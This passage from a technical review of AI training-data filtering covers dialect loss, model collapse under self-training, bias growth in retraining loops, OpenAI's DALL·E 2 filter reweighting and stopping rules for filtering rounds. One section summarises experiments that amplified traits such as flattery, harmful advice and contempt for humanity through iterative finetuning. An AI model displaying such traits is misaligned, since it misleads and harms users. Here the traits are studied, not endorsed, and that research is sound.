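These losses have to be weighed against the benefits of filtering, which the audits mostly don't measure. In the experiments described earlier, removing weapons information or toxic text from training data did have benefits.

Even the sexual-word blocklist had some of its intended effect. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of African American Language whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate texts in that language from C4. The blocklist had removed many of the texts they judged inappropriate, but they also judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate. These results are rough because the speakers agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.19).

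Benchmark results give some support to CLIP filtering. Hong and colleagues note that DataComp's developers tried many ways of choosing images, and that the best one included CLIP filtering. The developers judged success largely by tests such as recognising ImageNet's categories. Nicolicioiu and colleagues later found that CLIP's selection did worse than the whole pool when training lasted longer.

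Filtering can harm a model in ways that the chosen benchmark doesn't measure. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open dataset for training models on images and text, cites a 2024 study of captioned web images. The study found that keeping only the English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but reduced the model's cultural understanding and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. FineVision's developers also tried filtering their own data with four quality scores from a prompted model, but found that none worked well.

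The audits of text filters show that some groups lose more text than others, but none of them compared a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the unfiltered corpus. It is plausible that a model trained on less of a dialect will understand it less well. The size of that effect is unknown, and it could be negligible when a large corpus loses only a little of the dialect. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people may prefer that developers leave their writing out.

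The evidence makes a good case against dropping whole documents because of single words, since that method removes so much medical and legal text along with the pornography. Dodge and colleagues also recommend against it. But the evidence doesn't support giving up filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography could use a list of banned words to find suspicious documents and then have a classifier, checked by people, decide which to drop.

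### Estimating the effect of several filters

Hemmatian and colleagues came closest to an audit across several steps when they filtered Reddit comments about six social distinctions. They repeated the filtering for each distinction until fewer than 10% of the comments in a sample were irrelevant. Age, sexuality and body weight needed only one round of filtering with a classifier and pattern matching, while the other three needed more.

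Trained raters agreed on 95–99% of the comments in the final samples, but those samples can't show what each topic lost. Topics that went through more steps had more chances to lose relevant comments, so comparing their sizes in the finished corpus could be misleading.

Developers cannot work out the effect of several filters by adding up results from single passes, because the combined loss depends on how much the filters overlap. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter in isolation and acknowledge that developers normally use several in sequence.

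Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison of three toxicity classifiers shows that the amount a second classifier removes after the first can vary widely. Perspective, a widely used tool, flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 2,155, including about 90% of Perspective's. Running Perspective after profanity-check would therefore remove fewer than 50 more sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of these. Running profanity-check after Dolma's classifier would therefore remove about 1,200 more.

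## Whether bias grows when models are retrained on their own output

Single-pass audits can't show whether a bias grows from round to round. Most research on that question is about training each model on the previous one's output, often after people or another model have selected the best of it.

A page on a rare subject, such as a village's history, stays in a pool of existing documents until a filter removes it. When a model is retrained on its own output, it has to write about the subject again in every round, so the subject can disappear either because a selector rejects the text or because the model happens not to write about it.

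### Loss without any selection

Suppose one document in 1,000 is about the village, and each model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. The first model generates 1,000 documents, and the next model trains only on these. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, in which case no later model can learn about it. If some do, the subject can still disappear in the next round. Even if nobody rejects any documents, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

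In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) analyse this process for a simple language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. They prove a formula for the expected squared error of its estimates. If every round uses n generated examples and no human text, the error eventually reaches n times that of the first model, by which point a single word has replaced all the others.

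Fresh human text limits the damage. If it makes up a share α of the training data in every round, and the samples are large and constant in size, the error settles at about 1 / (α(2 − α)) times that of the first model. This is 5.3 times if a tenth of the text is human and 1.3 times if half is. If the samples keep growing instead, the error falls to zero.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider a detector that tries to remove machine-written text before training. Suppose 10% of the text is human-written, and the detector wrongly removes 10% of that and misses 20% of the machine-written text. The human share rises to 33%, but only 27% of the text remains. By their formulas, the error then settles at 6.7 times the first model's, compared with 5.3 times without the detector, because the smaller sample raises the error more than the higher human share lowers it. If the developer collects enough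 text to restore the original sample size, the error settles at 1.8 times the first model's. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes don't depend on what the text is about.

### How repeated selection shrinks a group

Selection adds a consistent push in one direction. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, where a selector picks a favourite from several candidates, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^r. The reward r is a number for how much the selector likes the item. If there are many candidates, each round changes the probability of an item x as follows:

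new probability = old probability × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's current output)

Dividing by the average makes the probabilities add up to one. After t rounds, selection has multiplied the original probability by a factor proportional to e^(t × r), so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with rewards ten times as large. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's preferences. That method penalizes moving away from the original model, and t rounds of selection correspond to a penalty of strength 1/t.

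For example, suppose 10% of the first model's output is in a dialect, and the selector's reward for it is lower by 0.2. This is a weak preference. In a choice between one dialect text and one standard text, the selector would still pick the dialect 45% of the time. But each round with many candidates multiplies the ratio of dialect to standard text by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82:

| Rounds | Dialect share, many candidates | Dialect share, two candidates |
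|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With only two candidates to choose from, the selector has less influence and the decline takes roughly twice as long. The calculation leaves out loss through sampling, which would add to the decline.

The same arithmetic can apply to existing documents. Young describes a variant of nested filtering that reweights documents by preference instead of dropping them, and the weights have the same exponential form.

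A group's share of the data can shrink even if the selection rule takes no account of groups. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common categories. In each round, they kept 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures it produced, favouring those that a classifier labelled with the most confidence, whatever the label. Over 20 rounds, the categories' shares became increasingly unequal, because the classifier tends to be more confident about some categories than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the classifier's average confidence still rose.

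Real data would also help in the dialect example. If half of each round's training text came from the original source, the dialect's share would settle at about 8.6%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the original data, but with four candidates per choice, their guarantee holds only if selected output makes up less than a quarter of the training data.

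### When selectors disagree

The decline towards zero depends on every selection following the same preference. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study selectors with two different preferences, whose rewards are r₁ and r₂. A share q of the selections follows the first and the rest follow the second. With many candidates, each round multiplies an item's probability by

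q × e^r₁(x) / (average of e^r₁) + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x) / (average of e^r₂)

As the items that the first preference favours become rarer, the average of e^r₁ falls. This protects the remaining items, because each gets a larger boost whenever someone with that preference chooses.

Suppose 30% of the selections come from people who give dialect a reward 2 higher than standard text, and 70% from people who do the reverse. The dialect's share rises from 10% to about 24% and stays there. If both reward differences are only 0.2, the dialect disappears. To survive at that difference, it would need more than 45% of the selections to favour it, compared with about 12% when the difference is 2.

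Where both kinds of text survive, their final shares depend on the selectors, not the original data. Falahati and colleagues prove that the share of text favoured by the first preference approaches q as the two preferences move further apart. Under their assumptions, the share of anything that neither preference favours shrinks to zero. Varied selectors can therefore preserve a dialect that some of them favour, but not the many rare subjects that none of them particularly favours.

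Falahati and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with preferences that each favoured one category. They report the entropy of the final mix, which is easier to read when converted into an equivalent number of equally common categories:

| Preferences | Entropy | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 | 2.2 |
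| Two, used equally | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five, used equally | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Balanced preferences preserved several categories, but a preference that decided 30% of the selections had almost no lasting effect. In theory, it could have survived if the two preferences differed enough. They may have overlapped too much, or imperfect training may have added to the loss. Even with five preferences, only about half of the original diversity remained.

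### Where a verifier leads

A developer can use a verifier, a person or model that accepts or rejects each generated item, instead of choosing preferred items. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse this method for linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of these numbers and accepts a generated data point only if the point is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

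Retraining a model on output that a verifier has filtered usually helps at first. A model trained on little real data makes large random errors, and the verifier rejects many of the resulting data points, so the next model's estimates vary less. They also move towards the values the verifier treats as correct, which adds bias if those values are wrong. One round improves the model if it reduces random error more than it increases bias.

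Yi and colleagues prove that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimates eventually converge on the verifier's, so the model takes on the verifier's bias. Suppose the true value is 100, the first model's estimate is 110, and the verifier's is 98. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the next estimates are 104, 101, 99.5 and 98.8. The error falls from 10 to 0.5 in three rounds, then rises towards 2. A stricter verifier makes the estimates converge faster, but on the same value.

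Their experiments show the early gains more clearly than the later reversal. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier had learned from 60,000 real images. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off at an FID of 21.2, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images reached 17.6. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains or made the generator worse.

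Yi and colleagues selected the top 10% separately for each digit so that the digits easiest to generate would not dominate. The verifier still rejected a disproportionate share of the harder kinds of image. They give this as one reason the improvement stopped.

In a second experiment, a small language model learned to summarise news articles. For 15 rounds, it trained on the one-eighth of its own summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Its scores rose and then stabilised, while a model that trained on unselected summaries did not improve. In both experiments, the verifier supplied information from real data that the model didn't have, unlike in Self-Filtering, where the model itself scores the data. Neither experiment measured effects on particular groups of people or dialects.

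### Biographies of men and women

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured a gap between groups. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies written by people and spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model generate a new set of biographies, trained on that set, and repeated the process for five rounds.

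They had the model complete biographies from their first 30 tokens, so on average nearly half of the text was still human-written. They also had it write new biographies after seeing three human-written examples. Each method had a continued version, in which the same model kept training, and a restarted version, in which every round began again from an earlier model.

To measure bias, they asked each model to choose between two professions for biographies that it had not trained on. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, and then combined the 28 differences into one figure, the root mean square. The table gives this gap in percentage points:

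| Training text | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, continued | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Completed openings, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

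Generated text probably caused the increases, because the gap never rose above its starting level when the model kept training on human biographies. Some of these increases followed familiar stereotypes. With completed openings and continued training, the model recognised female nurses more often than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 points to 43 after five rounds.

Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that the gap widened while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. But such a fall doesn't show that the model is getting better, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and generated text can become easier to predict as it becomes more uniform. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 in the runs with human biographies, which the model had seen several times.

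In the first round with completed openings and continued training, the gap grew by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. By the fourth round the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1% to 33.8%, but repeated training on human-written biographies lowered it almost as much, to 34.6%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from repeated training on biographies of any kind.

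The evidence that bias grows steadily is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With completed openings and restarts, almost all of the increase came in the first round. With new biographies and continued training, the gap peaked in the second round and then shrank almost to its starting level. By then the model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which could explain the smaller gap, since random guesses don't favor any group.

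The gaps for single professions also swung widely. With new biographies and restarts, the gap for physicians was 8 points in the third round, 52 in the fourth and 17 in the fifth. Proskurina and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it is hard to separate trends from chance. They conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. That fits the runs with completed openings, but with new biographies the restarted model ended with the larger gap.

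### Traits that mostly stay the same

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that training models on their own output is roughly idempotent. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical and emotional tone, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. The models were from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

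Another language model scored how strongly each trait appeared in answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. They compared three kinds of training. Two train the model to imitate earlier output, either as chat answers or as free-standing documents. The third, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model.

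| Training | Each cycle starts from | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Rare, and hard to reproduce |
| Imitating documents | Original model | 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | None found |
| Preference pairs | Previous model | In most settings for some traits |
| Preference pairs | Original model | Mostly none |

The 12 runs with amplified documents were 4% of the total. Five were for bliss, two for harmful advice and five for pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA. Small changes often made the effect disappear. In one test with Qwen3-32B, bliss and harmful advice both grew when each cycle used 30 generated documents, but not when it used 50.

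Amplification in chat answers was just as fragile. Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had shown it, changing only the random choices. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained that model. Strong amplification usually ruined the text as well, and one model with amplified optimism ended up producing little except good-luck emojis.

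With preference training, by contrast, superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous model. The answers often remained coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and harmful advice hardly at all. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

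The exponential rule helps explain this pattern. Imitation without selection is like giving every text the same reward, so it should not push a trait in one direction. Preference training that always favours the latest model over the original does, and these pushes add up when each round continues from the previous model. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself to cause amplification, since the model that kept imitating its own documents showed none.

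### Why the two experiments differ

The results conflict less than the titles do. In the biography experiment, much of the increase in bias came with the first round of generated text, and later rounds often added little. The largest rise was about 7 points, while Roe and colleagues ignored any change under 15. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high threshold can miss a moderate change that matters for a small group.

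Mystical language also differs from the gap between men and women because it appears in almost every answer, so the next model can copy it directly. The gap depends on how well a model recognises less typical people, such as male nurses. Generated biographies may describe such people in less varied or more stereotyped terms, which could make real ones harder for later models to recognise. This would be a loss of rare material, but Proskurina and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

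The amount of data may matter too. Each round of the biography experiment used nearly 28,000 texts, while each round in most of the trait experiments used between a few dozen and about 1,000. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold at the scale of pretraining. They also cite a study by Ze Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, a much older model, became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on its own articles.

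Another possible cause is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model produces less likely words. Proskurina and colleagues set it to 0.9, and any value below 1 makes those words rarer. At 0.9, if a model has two options and gives one a probability of 10%, that option will appear only 8% of the time. If each new model reproduced the previous model's output frequencies exactly, the option's share would fall to 2.4% after five rounds. Temperature alone can't explain the disagreement, because Roe and colleagues used 0.8 for preference training and still mostly saw no growth in bias when they restarted each cycle.

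Neither experiment filtered existing documents. Like preference training, a filtering loop involves selection in every round, but a developer who trains each new filter from scratch doesn't carry over the previous model's weights. Bias could then grow only through the selected documents or the examples used to train the filter.

### When feedback stays within limits

An earlier result gives a condition under which bias can't keep growing. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a dataset that grows in every round by m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The next model trains on everything collected so far. If the bias of each model's output is within δ of the bias in its training data, the total amplification never exceeds

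δ × (m + k) / m

For example, suppose δ is one percentage point. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the bias can grow by at most two points, however many rounds there are. With nine model labels for every human one, the limit is ten points. Without new human labels, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

A model's accuracy doesn't guarantee a small δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of whom are nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse. If pictures labeled this way are added until the dataset doubles in size, the share labeled nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses is less accurate but leaves the share unchanged.

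Their experiments broadly followed this pattern. Bias stayed within the predicted limit when they trained image classifiers on skewed labels. In a task of identifying the people and actions in pictures, the model's output differed more from its training data at the start, and gender bias grew rapidly. With language models, toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the models sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable continuation.

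A similar loop arises when a filter's own labels train the next filter, as in the *Ultra-FineWeb* experiments. The theorem assumes that the examples people label and those the model labels come from the same distribution, so it wouldn't apply if a developer let the filter label most documents and sent people only the borderline ones.

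## Correcting the losses and deciding when to stop

A developer who finds that a filter has removed too much of a group's material can correct for the loss in several ways, some of which don't require restoring the material. The best-documented early example is the image generator DALL·E 2. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the training images, found that the filter made a model more biased, and corrected most of the shift it could measure.

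### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from a pool of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The team wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. People then labeled more images in repeated rounds to improve the classifier.

Some of the images people labeled were ones that the current classifier had flagged. The team set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, which meant that most of the flagged images were harmless. Training on these labels made the classifier flag fewer harmless images, but people couldn't find the bad images it missed by checking only the ones it flagged.

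To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled data, and noted which violent or sexual images the versions tended to misjudge. It then searched the pool for similar-looking images and had people label them too. This method needs a known example to start from, so it can miss a kind of bad image that nobody has labelled. DeepSeekMath's search of websites where its filter had already found mathematics also depends on known examples.

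OpenAI removed nothing until these rounds were over. It then ran the final classifier on the whole pool with a threshold that favoured recall, reasoning that it's easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filter removed about 5% of the images. Most of the removed images didn't violate the content policy, so the filter wrongly removed millions.

### Correcting the skew with weights

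To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered images. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

The team then counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the pool may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifier may be biased. The change in the captions is surprisingly small compared with that in the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. The filter may have removed many more women from some kinds of picture, or the model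 may have amplified a small change.

The repair gives each remaining image a training weight. A weight of 2 doubles the image's influence, much as if the model saw it twice. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a pool with equal numbers of each. Two-thirds of the remaining images show cats, and doubling the weight of each dog image restores the balance.

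With real data, the developer may not know which groups need more weight. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered sets, to estimate which set an image came from. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example with cats and dogs, a classifier that recognises only the species would give these weights:

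| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfiltered set | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered set | 33% | 67% |
| Probability of coming from the unfiltered set | 60% | 43% |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each dog again counts twice as much as each cat. This works only because the classifier is weak. A classifier powerful enough to reproduce the filter's decisions would identify every survivor and give them all the same weight (0.375, the share of the pool that is left), which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would learn broad categories instead of the filter's exact rule.

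With the weights, the changes for the two words shrank to about 1% and −1%. OpenAI lists the words inconsistently, so it is unclear which one became slightly more common. A model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model, though there are no figures for this. The weights are meant only to restore the pool's balance from before filtering, so any bias it already had remains.

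Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) used a similar method in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* to weight a large, biased dataset to match a small, better-balanced one. They advise checking on new data that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. An image given an 80% chance of coming from the balanced set gets a weight of 4, which is right only if 80% of such images do come from that set. They also warn that passing this check isn't enough. A classifier that gives every image a 50% chance would pass if half the images came from each set, but every weight would be 1 and the bias would remain.

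### What weights cannot restore

Choi and colleagues assume that both datasets contain the same kinds of item in different proportions. A filter that removes every page on a village's history breaks this assumption, because none of those pages is left to weight.

Weighting doesn't help much either when only a few pages survive. If the filter leaves 10 of 1,000 pages on a subject, giving each a weight of 100 restores the subject's share of the training, but the model learns nothing from the 990 removed pages. If one of the ten is garbage, it also counts 100 times.

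Large weights may also make a model memorise the items that receive them. Before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts from its training data and found a few hundred near-copies of training images. All the copied images had near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI removed such duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and found no more copying. Giving an item a large weight is like adding many exact duplicates of it, so it could bring the copying back.

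Evidence from text also suggests that repeating documents is a poor substitute for keeping a wider variety of them. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared different retention rates for Arabic web text. Keeping the best 10% and repeating it ten times, or the best 20% and repeating it five times, gave worse results overall than keeping 56%. A developer can limit the risk by capping the weights, but then the correction is only partial. *FineWeb2*, which repeats some documents for a different reason, allows at most ten repetitions.

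### Choosing between repairs

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the filter kept 40 of the 70 good dialect documents and dropped the other 30, along with 28 pieces of dialect spam. The table compares several repairs, on the assumption that a lower threshold for dialect would keep nine pieces of spam and 62 of the 70 good documents, which matches the filter's recall for the standard language.

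| Repair | Good dialect documents | Dialect spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 |
| Weight of 1.5 for dialect | 40, counted as 60 | 2, counted as 3 |
| Lower threshold for dialect | 62 | 9 |
| Return a random tenth of all discards | 43 | 5 |
| Read every dialect discard and return the good ones | 70 | 2 |

A separate threshold for each group makes sense when the same score means different things in different groups. *FineWeb2* tested this with language identifiers, which assign a confidence score to their guess at a document's language. Earlier corpora had used a single threshold, such as 70%, for every language. In the tests, models for Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 80%, while the best threshold for Swahili was about 30%, which still removed almost 65% of the data.

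*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) sets thresholds by rank instead of by a fixed score. In Spanish, a threshold at the 60th percentile kept over 9% more tokens than *FineWeb2*'s rules and gave better training results. But using the same percentile for every group is fair only if each group has the same proportion of good text. Setting thresholds by group also requires reliable group labels.

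Mixing some unfiltered data back in needs no labels, so it can protect rare kinds of material that nobody has thought to list. In the Self-Filtering experiments, mixing did better than training on the selected pairs alone. However, mixing also brings back unwanted material. In the example, a random tenth of the discards contains 36 documents, and 26 of them are spam. Mixing is therefore unsuitable when the filter is meant to remove something like weapons instructions.

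Restoring only the wrongly dropped items is more precise, but it requires a way to find them. *FineWeb2* used lists of characteristic words to remove text that wasn't in the intended small language. Some lists were too strict, so the pipeline kept a rejected page if its web address contained the language's code, name or a related domain ending. This rule works because an address doesn't depend on the vocabulary that misled the filter, but it misses wrongly rejected pages whose addresses have none of these features.

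A developer can restore discarded data even after training, if the discards still exist. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, which sharply reduced the number of people in the training images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes how the company loosened the filter within weeks and fine-tuned the same model on the larger dataset. The company reports better anatomy and hands but gives no measurements.

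None of these repairs improves the filter's own judgement. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, compares two ways of training a filter to treat six varieties of English more equally. One uses equal amounts of text from each variety, which is often impossible for a rare dialect. The other adjusts the filter to reduce its errors on whichever variety it handles worst. This works with unequal amounts, but the training data must contain some dialect text.

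If the criterion itself is too broad, the best repair is to narrow it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card gives no figures for either effect.

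Repairing the filter did not make the model balanced. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in its images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI doesn't trace this to the filter, and ChatGPT was by then expanding users' prompts, which may have affected the results. In response, the company changed those expansions to describe more diverse people. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a similar fix that OpenAI had already used for prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. Changing prompts can make a model show more of what it has learned, but it can't replace what the filter removed from the training data.

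### When rounds stop finding anything new

After repairing a filter, the developer has to decide whether to run another round. Shao and colleagues stopped the DeepSeekMath search when its last two rounds overlapped by nearly 98%. This shows that the results had nearly stopped changing, but not that the search had found everything. Running an unchanged classifier twice would give an overlap of 100%, however much it missed. The new 2% was about 2.4 billion tokens, and it matters whether these came from familiar sites or from a kind of site the search had only begun to find.

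A 98% overlap means less when a filter keeps most of its pool. DeepSeekMath kept fewer than one page in 1,000, so two random selections of that size would share almost no pages. If a filter keeps 95% of its pool, two random selections would share 95% of their documents. A 98% overlap would then mean that 38% of the discarded documents had changed since the previous round.

Lawyers searching for evidence and researchers reviewing medical studies can't read every document either, so they also have to decide when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes several of the rules these reviewers use. A common one is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, but this often misses too many relevant ones.

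Another rule tests the search against documents found without it. People read random documents until they have found ten relevant ones, then run the search without giving it those ten, and stop when it has found them all. If the search had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all ten would be under 3%. A developer can do the same with good pages that people found independently, as long as none of those pages enters the seed set.

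### Estimating what two filters missed

Two different filters can be used to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 800 good documents and the other finds 500, of which 450 are the same. The first filter found 450 of the second's 500, or 90%. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the first should also have found about 90% of all the good documents, so the total is

800 × 500 / 450 ≈ 889

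Together the filters found 850, which leaves about 39 that both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two authors searching for papers to include in a literature survey.

People have to check that the documents are good before counting them. If the second filter's list also contained 125 pieces of spam that the first had rejected, and nobody removed them, the estimate would rise to 1,111. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that false items can multiply the estimate by the reciprocal of the list's precision, here 1/0.8. If there are millions of documents, the developer can estimate the three counts by sampling the documents that only the first filter kept, that only the second kept, and that both kept.

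The method also assumes that every good document is equally easy to find. Suppose the same documents divide like this:

| | Standard language | Dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the first filter | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Found by the second filter | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Found by both | 440 | 10 | 450 |
| Found by at least one | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| Estimated total | 784 | 200 | 889 |

The overall estimate is that the filters have found 96% of the good documents. Separate estimates for the standard language and dialect put the total at 984. By these estimates, the filters have found 98% of the good documents in the standard language but only 40% of those in dialect. The dialect figure is rough because it depends on ten shared documents. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* also makes separate estimates for groups that its two sources record at different rates.

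Even separate estimates fail if both filters miss the same kind of good document. Adding 200 good documents that neither filter recognises would not change the overlap, so the estimate would still be 889. The ten language models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shared so many mistakes that they provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so comparing the two best filters may be especially misleading.

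A third source can help reveal such dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count disease cases from several records, recommends using at least three sources for this reason. For a filter, the third source should find documents in a different way, such as through a search engine or a list of websites from people who know the subject.

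Bron and colleagues use five classifiers, and people read every document that these propose. In one simulated search of 2,481 documents, the classifiers had found 92 relevant ones after 500 readings. Exactly one classifier had found 40 of these, and exactly two had found 33. As with the Good–Turing estimate, many documents found only once suggest that others remain unfound. Chao's estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a number:

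missed documents ≈ (found once)² / (2 × found twice) = 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 24

The estimated total was 116 documents, with a 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145. The true total was 120. The formula tends to underestimate the total because some documents are harder to find than others. A cautious developer would stop only when the number found is close to the top of the interval.

### What a sample of discards can prove

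Reading discarded documents avoids the problem of shared blind spots because it doesn't rely on a second filter. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that nobody can put a useful limit on a filter's losses without reading discards, because the kept documents would look the same even if every discarded one were good.

If a random sample of 299 discards contains no good documents, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all discards are good. The filter's recall also depends on how much good material it kept. Suppose it dropped 900 million documents, of which up to 9 million could be good. If it kept 90 million good documents, its recall is at least about 91%. If the target subject was rare and it kept only 5 million, its recall could be as low as 36%.

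No method of choosing which discards to read can avoid this limit. To rule out 1,000 lost pages among 900 million discards, people would have to read hundreds of thousands of discards, even if they chose each one based on the last. For small groups, the developer therefore needs a way to narrow down where the lost pages might be, such as a list of websites.

As with the reference sample, the developer can't use the same labels to both correct and test the filter. Drawing a fresh sample in every round solves this, but each test has some chance of passing a bad filter. With ten tests at 95% confidence, the chance of this happening at least once could be as high as 40%. Keeping the total risk to 5% requires 528 clean discards per round instead of 299.

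For nested filtering, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a way to avoid the larger samples. The developer runs all the rounds in advance, marking documents as dropped without deleting them, and sets a limit on the loss of good documents. People then check the discards after round one, round two and so on, stopping at the first failure, and the developer keeps the last version that passed. The risk of accepting a version that loses too much is at most 5%, however many rounds there are, because each round can only add to the losses. The filters must be fixed before anyone looks at the labels from these checks, so any human corrections during the loop need separate samples.

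### A combined stopping rule

High recall is not always worth pursuing. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that recall measures the share of relevant documents found, not whether the reader has enough to answer the question. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the expected benefit of further work against its downsides. For training data, the downsides of another round include the computing and human reading it requires and the good documents it may lose.

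A practical rule can combine three checks, with limits that the developer sets before the first round:

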